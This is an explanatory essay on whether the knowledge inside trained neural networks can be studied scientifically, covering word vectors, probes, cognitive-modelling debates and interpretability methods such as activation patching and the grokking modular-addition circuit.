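# Can the Knowledge Inside Trained Neural Networks Be Studied Scientifically?

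## What is the knowledge in a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets these numbers automatically, by running many examples through the function and adjusting the numbers slightly until the outputs are right. Apart from what the designers built into the layout, any information the network has about its data must therefore be in those numbers. For about forty years, researchers have been trying to find out what networks learn and whether it can teach them anything about language, minds or information.

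A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units in the layer below, multiplies each one by the strength of its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum (turning negative sums into zero, for instance). The connection strengths are the *weights*, which change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are the *activations*, which differ from input to input.

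Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves each one slightly that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex. The network starts with random weights. After each male face, the weights are adjusted to make the "male" output slightly higher and the "female" output slightly lower for that face. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds.

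### Words as points in a space

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes a "skip-gram" network with a simple task. It receives one word and has to predict the words that occur near it, up to ten positions away on either side. For each word in the vocabulary, the network has a row of a few hundred weights, called the word's vector. When the word comes in, the activations are a copy of that row. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" appear near many of the same words in newspapers, so the same numbers can be used to predict the neighbours of either, and training makes their rows more alike without using dictionary definitions.

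Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, three hundred numbers fix a point in a space of three hundred dimensions. An input's *representation* is the pattern of activations that stands for it, and a layer's *latent space* is the space of all possible patterns at that layer. In this space of word vectors, words with related meanings lie close together. Directions seem to correspond to meanings too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen". On a test of nearly 20,000 such analogies, the skip-gram network correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. A *feature* is a property that a network encodes, often as a direction in latent space. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how far this idea extends beyond word vectors.

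The king and queen example is weaker than it looks, though, because the search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, allowed those words as answers, accuracy on the same test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures the program returned the second term, so that man is to king as woman is to king. The step from "man" to "woman" often points roughly the right way but is so short that the nearest word is still the starting word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agreed that the standard test is flawed, but using better measures they had developed, they still found that several popular sets of word vectors encode linguistic regularities.

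A study from cognitive science gives better evidence that the vectors contain useful information. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) drew a line through the space from words like "small" and "tiny" to words like "big" and "huge", and noted where each animal's vector fell along it. They did the same for danger, intelligence, wealth and other properties, in 52 combinations of a category with a property, and asked people to rate the same items on a sliding scale. The median correlation between the vectors and the human ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after adjusting for disagreement among the raters. Results varied widely, with a correlation of 0.94 for first names ordered by gender and −0.15 for cities ordered by cost. Still, for many properties, vectors built only from counts of which words appear near each other put things in roughly the order that people do.

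### Decoding it, using it, following a rule

Whether the vectors "know" that a rhinoceros is bigger than a mouse depends on how much "knowing" requires. Grand and colleagues read sizes off the vectors from outside, and their experiment did not involve any system that uses the small-to-big line to do something.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates several notions of representation that are often confused. In the most permissive sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, so your heart rate represents your excitement. But the information in a state may be irrelevant to the task. The brain of a rat looking for food in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help the rat find the food but would help if it decided to climb out.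 Relevant information can also be in a format that is hard to use. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. And information that is both relevant and easy to read may still have no effect on what the animal does.

Decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with networks whose task did not. A *probe*, which is a small model trained to predict a property from activations, recovered the property about equally well from both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result in brains. Researchers could decode the category of a seen object from large parts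 of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predicted how people went on to categorise it. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation that supposedly carries it and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Knowledge can also mean following a rule, but it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which rule a network follows. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that pointy ears mean cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat equally well. An expert system's rules are written out in a database, where a programmer can look them up, but a trained network has no such list. Budding therefore borrows the notion of *tacit knowledge* from the philosopher Martin Davies, which lies between merely conforming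 to a rule and having it written out. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if one internal cause handles all the cases that fall under the rule.

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" and a dozen similar sentences with "Paris". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or it may use one shared component for all of them. Both would produce the same answers, but editing the model can show which is the case. Changing a shared component should change every answer, while changing one of several separate memories should leave the other answers alone. Budding discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights to move the Eiffel Tower to another city. The model then gave the new location in response to paraphrased prompts and used it in related answers. When the tower was moved to Berlin, for example,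 the model's walking directions to it went past the Brandenburg Gate. Budding considers this convincing but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge.

A finding may establish that information is present, that a network uses it, or that the network has a rule. If animal sizes can be decoded from word vectors, then ordinary text contains information about animal sizes, and a learner could in principle get it from reading. This does not show how any network or person answers a question about animals. Researchers would need evidence that the network or person uses the information. To say that a network has a rule, they need evidence that the same mechanism covers the whole range of cases.

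### Counting in bits

Information theory measures the permissive notion. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, where one bit is one answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip, because heads is so likely that a good code can record a long run of flips using an average of less than half a bit each. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. In general, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome.

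*Mutual information* is the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and reports the result, but misreports it one time in ten, at random. Before the report, you are missing 1 bit. Afterward, you are still missing 0.47 bits, because you are as uncertain as you would be about a coin that lands one way nine times in ten. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits. Replacing the report with a network's activations and the coin with some property of the input gives a measure of how much the activations reveal about that property.

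Mutual information does not account for how hard the information is to extract, so an encrypted file has as much of it as the original. By this measure, the retina has at least as much information about an object in view as any later stage of visual processing that relies only on the retina's signals, because processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Mutual information therefore does not capture what brains and networks clearly achieve by processing their input.

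The same arithmetic does help explain the word vectors. For two words, divide the probability that they occur together by the probability you would expect if they were unrelated, and take the logarithm. This is their *pointwise mutual information*, and its average over all pairs is the mutual information. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) start from a table of these values for every pair of words. They assume that each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, female or not) and that each attribute multiplies the word's chance of occurring near a given neighbour by a separate factor. Only the gender factor changes between "king" and "queen", and the same is true of "man" and "woman". Because logarithms turn products into sums, going from the male word to the female one changes the values in the table by the same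 amounts in both cases, which makes the directions between the word vectors parallel. Without the logarithm, royalty would rescale the gender difference and the analogy would hold only roughly. On text from Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

This result is modest but unusually complete. It traces a structure inside a trained system to a statistical pattern in the data, and the explanation applies to the data whether or not anyone trains a network on it.

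### From family trees to a telescope

Researchers have looked inside networks for what they have learned since *connectionism*, a movement in cognitive science that aimed to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented one of its best-known models, which learned to produce the past tense of English verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model mastered 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training, after a phase of producing forms like "broked", much as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that it handled some new regular verbs badly and so had never learned the rule. Their exchange began a long dispute over whether networks can do what symbolic systems do.

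Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network, from the same year, is closer to the present question, because Hinton opened it up. The data described two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with trees of the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. It had to squeeze each person through a layer of only six units, and when Hinton examined the weights, he found that one of the six separated the English from the Italians, while others tracked a person's generation or branch of the family. None of those categories appeared in the training data. The network had arrived at them because they made the relatives easier to predict. (Hinton, who had drawn up the trees, knew about them already.)

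Jeffrey Elman then applied the approach to sentences. His recurrent networks received their own previous activations along with each new word, which gave them a rudimentary memory. In work published in 1991, he trained one to predict the next word in sentences made from a 23-word vocabulary, including sentences like "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. The trained network activated only the words that could grammatically come next, even in sentences that were not in its training data. Critics such as Gary Marcus objected that it would fail on unfamiliar words.

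These studies used the network as a model of a mind. Chris Olah, then an intern with Google's deep learning group, suggested a different use in *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015), where he compared a network to a telescope. One can study the telescope, he wrote, "but the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". A network turns data that no human can take in whole into a form that is easier to inspect, so inspecting that form might teach us about the data. His main example was a map of Wikipedia. Colleagues at Google had trained a network to give every English article a vector, and Olah plotted a random sample of these vectors in two dimensions, keeping neighbouring articles close together. Most articles fell into a few large clusters, among them sport, music, films and biological species, and the size of the sport cluster surprised him. He also listed the words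 furthest along the direction from "woman" to "man", which had to do with the military, leadership and sport, and thought such lists might be useful to sociologists.

Olah did not oversell this work, and doubted that the map was "terribly useful". Arguably the most striking surprise in the essay was that a translation network's representation of an English sentence depended mostly on the sentence's first word, which is a finding about the network rather than about language. But the idea lasted. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described a version called "microscope AI", in which people would train a model on a body of data, study its insides, and act on what they learned without ever letting the model act. Applied to Google Translate, for example, this would give people the knowledge of languages that its translations depend on. Olah thought such systems were unlikely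 to compete with ones that act, and had more hope for using the same tools to check models for faults. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes him as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the insides of neural networks.

### What two sciences want from it

Cognitive scientists study trained networks to answer questions about learners, such as which parts of a language a system can learn from examples alone, which need something built in, and whether a network and a brain organise the same task in the same way. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) gives a reason to expect answers. A grayscale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible images far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. No system could memorise them all, so anything that reliably recognises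 cats must have internal states that reflect how the world is structured. Poldrack takes this to hold for both brains and artificial networks. The argument is persuasive, but it does not establish which structure a given network has found, or whether a brain relies on the same one.

The questions from information theory are about quantity. How many bits of its training data has a network absorbed? Which parts of an input does it keep from layer to layer, and which does it discard? Is there a measure that, unlike mutual information, increases when a network makes information usable?

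The complaint is that four decades of work have produced few answers. Researchers have become very good at finding things inside networks, but they have discovered far fewer new facts about language, minds or information. Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, praise the field's methods but find no general logic for inferring a network's mechanism from observations inside it. Drawing conclusions about the world from that mechanism is a further step, since a network may predict its data through a process quite unlike the one that produced the data. On their account, a mechanism found in a model is a hypothesis that researchers still have to test against the world.

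## What could such knowledge be evidence of?

Physics and biology use observation and experiment to study things nobody designed. Algebra and other formal sciences mainly use proof to study abstract structures. A trained network fits neither description well, because people made it and it is a mathematical function. One might think that everything in it can simply be looked up, which would leave nothing to discover.

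Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that interpretability is still a natural science, though a strange one because its objects are both artificial and formal. Engineers write the training procedure, which produces a solution that nobody wrote. The people who train a network to play Go better than any person usually can't say how it does so. Researchers have the network's mathematics from the start and run experiments to understand it, whereas other sciences start from observations and look for the mathematics behind them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will but would still have to work out why it rains.

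Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, start from the same fact and find it encouraging. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. The network's layout, the data, the loss and the rule for adjusting the weights are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and activation during training. They think the obstacle is complexity, because many numbers affect one another at once and the data have no simple description. Researchers who expect to make sense of this complexity are making a bet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of the bet the *principle of explanatory optimism*, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise.

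It doesn't seem to matter much that people made the network. Plastics and maize wouldn't exist without people either, yet chemists and biologists study them. It is less clear whether findings about a network are evidence of anything beyond that network.

### Learning mechanics and the steam engine

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, after the branch of physics that describes how forces move objects through space. During training, the weights change like the position of an object rolling down a landscape whose height is the loss. The theory would predict averages and totals, such as how fast the loss falls, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues want it to start from first principles, make predictions that simple experiments can check, and come with a clear statement of where it stops applying.

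Parts of a theory already exist. Engineers have to choose a learning rate, how far the weights move at each step, and a batch size, how many examples go into working out each step. If you double both and halve the number of steps, training follows nearly the same path. Theorists can derive this by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes with a network's width, the number of units in a layer, so engineers would have to search for it again on each large, expensive network. Theorists have worked out how to rescale the set-up so that the best rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. But no theory can yet reliably predict from first principles how steeply the loss of realistic networks falls as they grow. Sceptics add that competent people have looked for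 a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the successful networks are recent, and that major sciences have usually taken decades too.

These results are about training, not language or minds. Simon and colleagues use the steam engine to argue that the theory could apply more widely. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a good theory of them, and the engines helped to prompt thermodynamics, which explains much more than engines. Aeroplanes likewise encouraged a theory of flight that also applies to birds.

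Thermodynamics applies beyond the steam engine because its limits hold for any engine that runs on heat. To apply as broadly, learning mechanics would need laws that also hold for learners that don't use backpropagation, probably including the brain. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, note that learning in the brain relies on local information, which makes exact backpropagation implausible there. A rule about learning rates could be correct for networks trained with backpropagation but have no counterpart in how a child learns.

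Studying networks might also teach us about the world outside them, through the data they were trained on. Olah hoped for this when he compared a network to a telescope. Simon and colleagues see a chance of it if separately trained networks form similar representations because of a structure in their data, which for language come from people. But they warn that how similar the networks look depends on the similarity measure.

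### Marr's three levels

If a network and a person both add numbers correctly, they have something in common, but possibly not much. Cognitive scientists often describe what two systems share using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) applies these levels to trained networks. The *computational level* covers what a system does, as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The *algorithmic level* covers how it represents the inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The *implementation level* covers how physical parts or software carry out those steps. A cash register, for instance, adds prices (the computational level). It may do so by writing them as decimal digits and adding from the right, carrying ones (the algorithmic level), using either cogs or transistors (the implementation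 level).

Researchers have complete access to a network's implementation level and usually know its task, but they don't know its algorithm. Davies and Khakzar point out that, without some interpretation, one can only say that the activations are the representation and that the network's arithmetic is the algorithm. That description is true of every network and doesn't explain how any of them works. Simon and colleagues make a similar division, calling learning mechanics the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability their biology, and the study of their abilities and personalities their psychology. They expect the physics to be too low-level to explain what a feature means.

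The levels are harder to separate than they look. The essay *Marr's Three Levels* finds the scheme promising but misleading, and Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate one difficulty with an example from computing. A modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early, so the steps on the chip aren't quite the steps the programmer wrote. Which set of steps counts as "the algorithm" depends on what you are trying to explain.

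### Four uses of a network

The same experiment can support different conclusions. Studies of language models in cognitive science all give a model some input and record the response, so *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) sorts them by their goals and the inferences researchers draw from them. The knowledge inside networks has at least four uses, each with a different standard of success.

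A network can show that *something is learnable from certain data*. Linguists disagree about how much grammar children could pick up from what they hear. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from a body of text, then the text contained enough information for at least one kind of learner. This is a claim at the computational level. The claim holds if the researcher knows what was in the training data and the network gets new cases right, even if the network's inner workings don't resemble a person's. Researchers can also change the data, which they could never do with children. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, suggest removing one grammatical construction from everything a learner encounters. If a network fails to learn a rule, the evidence is weaker, because a different network might have learned it from the same data.

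A network can also be *a model of a mind*, or of part of one. To succeed, it must match the mind at the algorithmic level, which means it represents the problem in a similar way to a person and goes through similar steps. Besides giving right answers, it should make the mistakes people make, and damaging it should have effects like those of the corresponding brain damage in people.

Carvalho and Lampinen describe a case in which networks provided some evidence about the brain. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a brain region, to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Some had found that damage to it impaired people on "complex" objects, and others had found no such effect. Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through vision networks. People needed the region only when the odd one out wasn't distinguishable in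 a network's representation. The earlier experiments had called both kinds of picture "complex". The networks modelled the visual cortex well enough to settle the dispute, though this doesn't show that they process images by the same steps as the cortex.

A network can serve as *a source of hypotheses* however little it resembles a brain. A hypothesis may be at any of Marr's levels, and it succeeds if it holds up when tested on people, or on whatever else it is about. For example, vision networks rely on texture more than people do. Geirhos and colleagues studied this using pictures of one object with the texture of another. Their pictures helped to inspire experiments on people, in which the visual cortex also appeared to favour texture, so the human preference for shape must come from later processing. This finding about human brains does not depend on any facts about the networks.

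Finally, a network can be *of interest for itself*, for instance because people rely on it. Success is again at the algorithmic level, but the algorithm is the network's own, and explaining it need not imply anything about minds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for *explanatory faithfulness*, meaning that an explanation must reproduce the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, as well as its outputs.

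Trouble starts when researchers have evidence for one of these uses and draw a conclusion that belongs to another.

### From a network to a mind

A common slip is to go from "this network predicts people" to "this network works like people". Guest and Martin, who are cognitive scientists, wrote out the reasoning they found in published papers:

- If a network correlates with data on human behaviour or brains, then it does what people do.
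- This network correlates with such data.
- Therefore, it does what people do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Guest and Martin reject the first premise and think their colleagues don't believe it either. If it were true, a network that doesn't do what people do couldn't correlate with human data. But networks make bizarre mistakes on *adversarial images*. For example, a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after changes too slight for people to see. Researchers respond that the network needs different training or an extra part, not that the correlation was never there.

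They do accept the converse, according to Guest and Martin, which is that if a network works as people do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then a fallacy, called *affirming the consequent*. If it has rained, the street is wet, but the street may also be wet because a pipe burst.

A mental capacity is *multiply realisable* if very different physical systems can have it. Guest and Martin picture two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one with clockwork inside and the other with a chip. Both tell the time, but you can't learn how one works by opening the other. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, say that deep learning offers the most plausible man-made examples of multiple realisability so far. If networks acquire human abilities by other means, then a network's ability is a poor guide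 to how people do the same thing.

Guest and Martin's later paper, *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), contrasts the field's aims before and after about 2010. The earlier connectionists used networks to work out what their theories implied. One of them, James McClelland, warned that a good fit never justifies calling a model "the true explanation for the observed data". Some of the later researchers whom Guest and Martin quote treat prediction as the goal, or even equate it with understanding.

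Guest and Martin are right about the logic, but evidence in science rarely proves anything outright. A wet street is some evidence of rain, and how much depends on how often streets get wet without it. By Bayes' rule, a match between a network and a brain multiplies the odds that they share a mechanism by

(probability of a match if the mechanism is the same) ÷ (probability of a match if it is different).

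Suppose a network with the brain's mechanism would be certain to match the brain data. If 80% of networks with other mechanisms would also match, a match raises the odds that a network has the brain's mechanism by a factor of only 1.25. If 1% would, it raises them by a factor of 100. So a correlation means little until we know how often networks with other mechanisms would produce it too. Removing a part can help distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output, because they may respond differently.

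### Do the parts of a network stand for anything?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, raises a doubt about whether we can learn about the world in general from networks. Neuroscientists and AI researchers call a pattern of activations a representation if it does a job inside the system. Philosophers of science say that a model represents its target if the two correspond in relevant ways. Networks clearly have representations in the neuroscientists' sense, and it is easy to assume without justification that they also have them in the philosophers' sense.

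Models correspond to the things they represent to different degrees. In a simple regression that predicts people's weight from their height and age, nearly every term stands for something about the person. *Highly idealised* models correspond much less closely. For example, physicists have simulated fluids with a "lattice gas", in which particles hop around a flat grid in discrete time steps. This model can reproduce the large-scale patterns of a flow, but studying the grid would not show what water consists of.

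Duede argues that a trained network is at most a highly idealised model. People chose its inputs and outputs to stand for things in the world, but there is generally no good reason to think that the layers in between do so too. Duede discusses a network that uses the elements in a material to predict the energy involved in forming it. Its makers saw that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show. Each layer transforms the layer before it, so at best it represents that layer, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting rather than the orchard.

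Maps of the pixels that affect a network's answer don't help much either. The map for a picture of an eagle may highlight the beak, but the network could also be relying on the blurry background that wildlife photographs tend to have. If every unit helps represent everything, retraining the network or adding a single example changes what each unit contributes. Duede doubts that units with such changeable roles stand for definite things in the world, but thinks networks can still help science by supplying predictions to test theories against, suggesting ideas or saving computing time.

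This argument is about what people may assume by default, and evidence about a particular network can overturn that default. The point about retraining can be tested by experiment. Duede's suspicion is justified if a structure inside the network changes from one training run to the next, and much less justified if the structure keeps recurring. There is a better justification for the parallel directions in word vectors, because Korchinski and colleagues traced them to a pattern in text, though not to a pattern in the things the text describes.

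### The case for networks as cognitive models

Frank and Goodman, of Stanford University, think that networks can be good models of the mind if researchers train them on human-scale amounts of data and then test them with careful experiments. Hinton's family-tree network worked on names that he had coded for it, but current networks are *stimulus computable*, meaning they can take in pictures or sentences similar to those that people experience.

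This makes an accidental match less likely, but it doesn't justify inferring mechanism from correlation. A network trained on far more text than any person could read may get a sentence right because its training data included a very similar one. Limiting the data makes that explanation less likely, and careful experiments can separate explanations that ordinary examples don't distinguish. Yovel (2025) also recommends AI systems as models of psychological processes, citing their ability to produce human-like representations. Guest and Martin question whether such representations are human-like in more than a correlational sense.

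One reply to the two clocks is that the more a task demands, the fewer ways there are to do it. Carvalho and Lampinen take this idea, the *contravariance principle*, from Cao and Yamins. Telling the time is a very undemanding test of a clock. They also give an example from the psychology of learning. When people learn about two or three objects, their choices fit both a standard theory of learning from reward and a theory that combines simple association with working memory. The two theories predict different choices when people have to learn about a handful of objects at once.

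Whittington and Dorrell add some evidence from neuroscience. Networks could in principle solve a task in many different ways, yet trained networks often resemble brains. For example, networks that learn to track their position from their own movements develop the same type of circuit that biologists have found in flies. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that the resemblance comes from a preference for simple solutions and a few biological limits, such as the energy neurons need to fire. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and that nobody knows the brain's algorithm for vision, so there is nothing to compare the network's algorithm with.

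The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Guest and Martin allow that a network can be a mechanistic model if the researcher proposes a mechanism and then uses the correlations to test it. Carvalho and Lampinen want a simpler account of why each task-performing network behaves as it does, and they don't accept a model such as Centaur, which only learns to reproduce experimental data, as a theory. It seems fair to expect both sides to offer an explanation as well as a model that fits the data.

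### Four checks on a finding

The first question to ask about any finding from inside a network is whether it recurs across training runs. Training usually starts from random weights, so some of what ends up in a network is accidental. Researchers can check for this by training the network several times from different starting weights and looking for the same structure each time. Someone who only wants to understand one particular network can skip this, but a structure that appears in one run out of five is poor evidence about the data, let alone about minds.

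*Does it beat a null baseline?* Davies and Khakzar describe the worry that a flexible probe can memorise almost any set of labels, whichever network it is applied to. If a probe recovers each word's part of speech with 90% accuracy, but scores 88% when the experimenter labels each word at random, most of its score comes from its ability to memorise labels. An untrained network is another useful baseline, since some methods find plausible-looking features even there.

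*Do interventions confirm it?* The battery test is needed because a network may hold information it never uses. Changing the activation that marks a noun as plural should change the verb that follows and leave unrelated parts of the sentence alone. Interventions are easy in a network but much harder in a person, so claims about minds often have to rely on naturally occurring changes, such as injuries. The odd-one-out dispute could be tested because some people had damage to the relevant brain region.

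Five runs of the same design may agree because of the design, so the finding should also appear in networks of other sizes and architectures. Even then, Hu and colleagues insist that a claim about anything other than networks must be tested on the thing it describes. The texture result, for example, applies to the human brain because researchers measured human brains.

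## How do researchers read what a network has learned?

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its activations, but these are unlabeled numbers, and a medium-sized language model produces a few thousand of them at each layer for every word of input. Researchers use four main methods to get from these numbers to a claim such as "this network represents whether the subject is plural", and each method can mislead. They train probes, change activations and observe the effect on the output, use a second network to break activations into parts, or examine the units one at a time.

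### Probes and control tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. The researcher runs some sentences through the model, saves the layer's activations for each word, labels each word as a noun or a verb, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "noun" if the total is above a threshold.

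Even a linear probe can fit random labels. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 4,097 words. Researchers therefore score probes on examples they held back from training. That doesn't fully solve the problem, because common words appear in both sets, so memorising that "dog" is a noun still raises a probe's score.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed random labels as a baseline for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their *control task*, each word keeps the same random label, so "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. A probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. Probes with an extra layer, which were popular at the time, did well on the random labels too. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels and almost as well on the real ones, so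 their scores are better evidence of what the network has learned.

A selective probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. Probes also test only for properties that researchers have thought to label, so they are a poor tool for discovering a grammatical category that linguists have missed.

### Concepts as directions

When a linear probe works, its weights point along a direction in latent space, and the property increases in that direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that networks represent most concepts this way. In its usual form, the activations for an input are approximately a sum:

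activations ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

If a network represents features as directions, an angry sentence in French about football would have an anger component, a French component and a football component, and making it angrier would lengthen only the anger component. The step from "king" to "queen" in word vectors is an early example of such a direction. One reason to expect features to be directions is that each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, so it can read such a feature in one step.

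The hypothesis could be wrong, but it makes two predictions that often hold. Linear probes should do about as well as complicated ones, and adding a concept's direction to the activations should make the network behave as if the concept were present. Some features don't fit on a line, though. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too, and a position on a circle needs two directions to describe it. This is a fairly mild exception, since the circle lies in a plane and the plane can still be one component of the sum.

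### Changing activations on purpose

Researchers intervene on a feature to find out whether a network uses it. They can *ablate* the feature, which means replacing the activations that carry it with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the network then fails at a task, those activations mattered for the task. Researchers can also *steer* the network by adding a feature's direction to the activations.

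*Activation patching* is more informative because it tests what the activations stand for. Say a model completes "(4 + 3) × 2 =" with 14, and a researcher suspects that a group of activations holds the intermediate result, 7. The researcher runs the model on "(1 + 5) × 3 =", where the same group should hold 6, saves those activations, and then runs the first problem again with them swapped in. If the suspicion is right, the model should answer 12, which is 6 × 2. An answer of 18 would mean that the swap had carried over the whole second problem, and an answer of 14 would mean that the group didn't matter.

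Interventions are the best evidence available, but they have weaknesses. A large model has so many places to swap activations that a researcher who tries them all may find one that works by luck. Setting activations to zero or replacing them with activations from another input can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

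A deeper problem arises when researchers train a method to find the right thing to swap. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if such a method may first transform the activations in arbitrarily complicated ways, it can match practically any network to any algorithm. A successful swap is therefore only evidence if the method has limits. The usual limit is that the method may look only for directions, so a lot of the evidence from interventions leans on the linear representation hypothesis. (Simpler methods aren't immune either, since Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list several that produce plausible explanations of random networks.)

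### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known case of researchers working out a network's whole algorithm comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and co-authors. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113, where the count goes back to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

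The network soon got the training pairs right but almost all the other pairs wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After thousands more rounds of training, it began to get the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The network couldn't have memorised answers to pairs outside its training set, so it must have learned a method, which Nanda's team set out to find.

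The method is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30°, so 9 o'clock is at 270° and 5 o'clock at 150°. Turning by 270° and then by 150° makes 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Adding hours is the same as adding rotations, and sums past 12 wrap round automatically because a full circle returns to its starting point.

The network doesn't store angles. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the clock face. To get the coordinates for the sum of two angles *A* and *B*, it can use two identities from school trigonometry:

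cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 9 o'clock the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2 o'clock.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score equal to the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The right answer scores 1, because the angle is zero, and the hours on either side score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the dial, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score. Adding a second dial, where each hour moves the hand by five places instead of one, widens the gap. If the right answer is 2 o'clock, 3 o'clock is far from it on the second dial and scores −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, the right hour gets 2 and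 no other hour gets more than 1. The network that Nanda's team studied in most detail had five dials, each turning at a different speed.

They had several kinds of evidence for this. The weights the network used to read in the numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the numbers went from 0 to 112, and a few frequencies accounted for nearly all the variation. Most units in the middle layer followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, as the identities require. A formula with one cosine for each of the five dials explained about 95% of the variation in the network's outputs.

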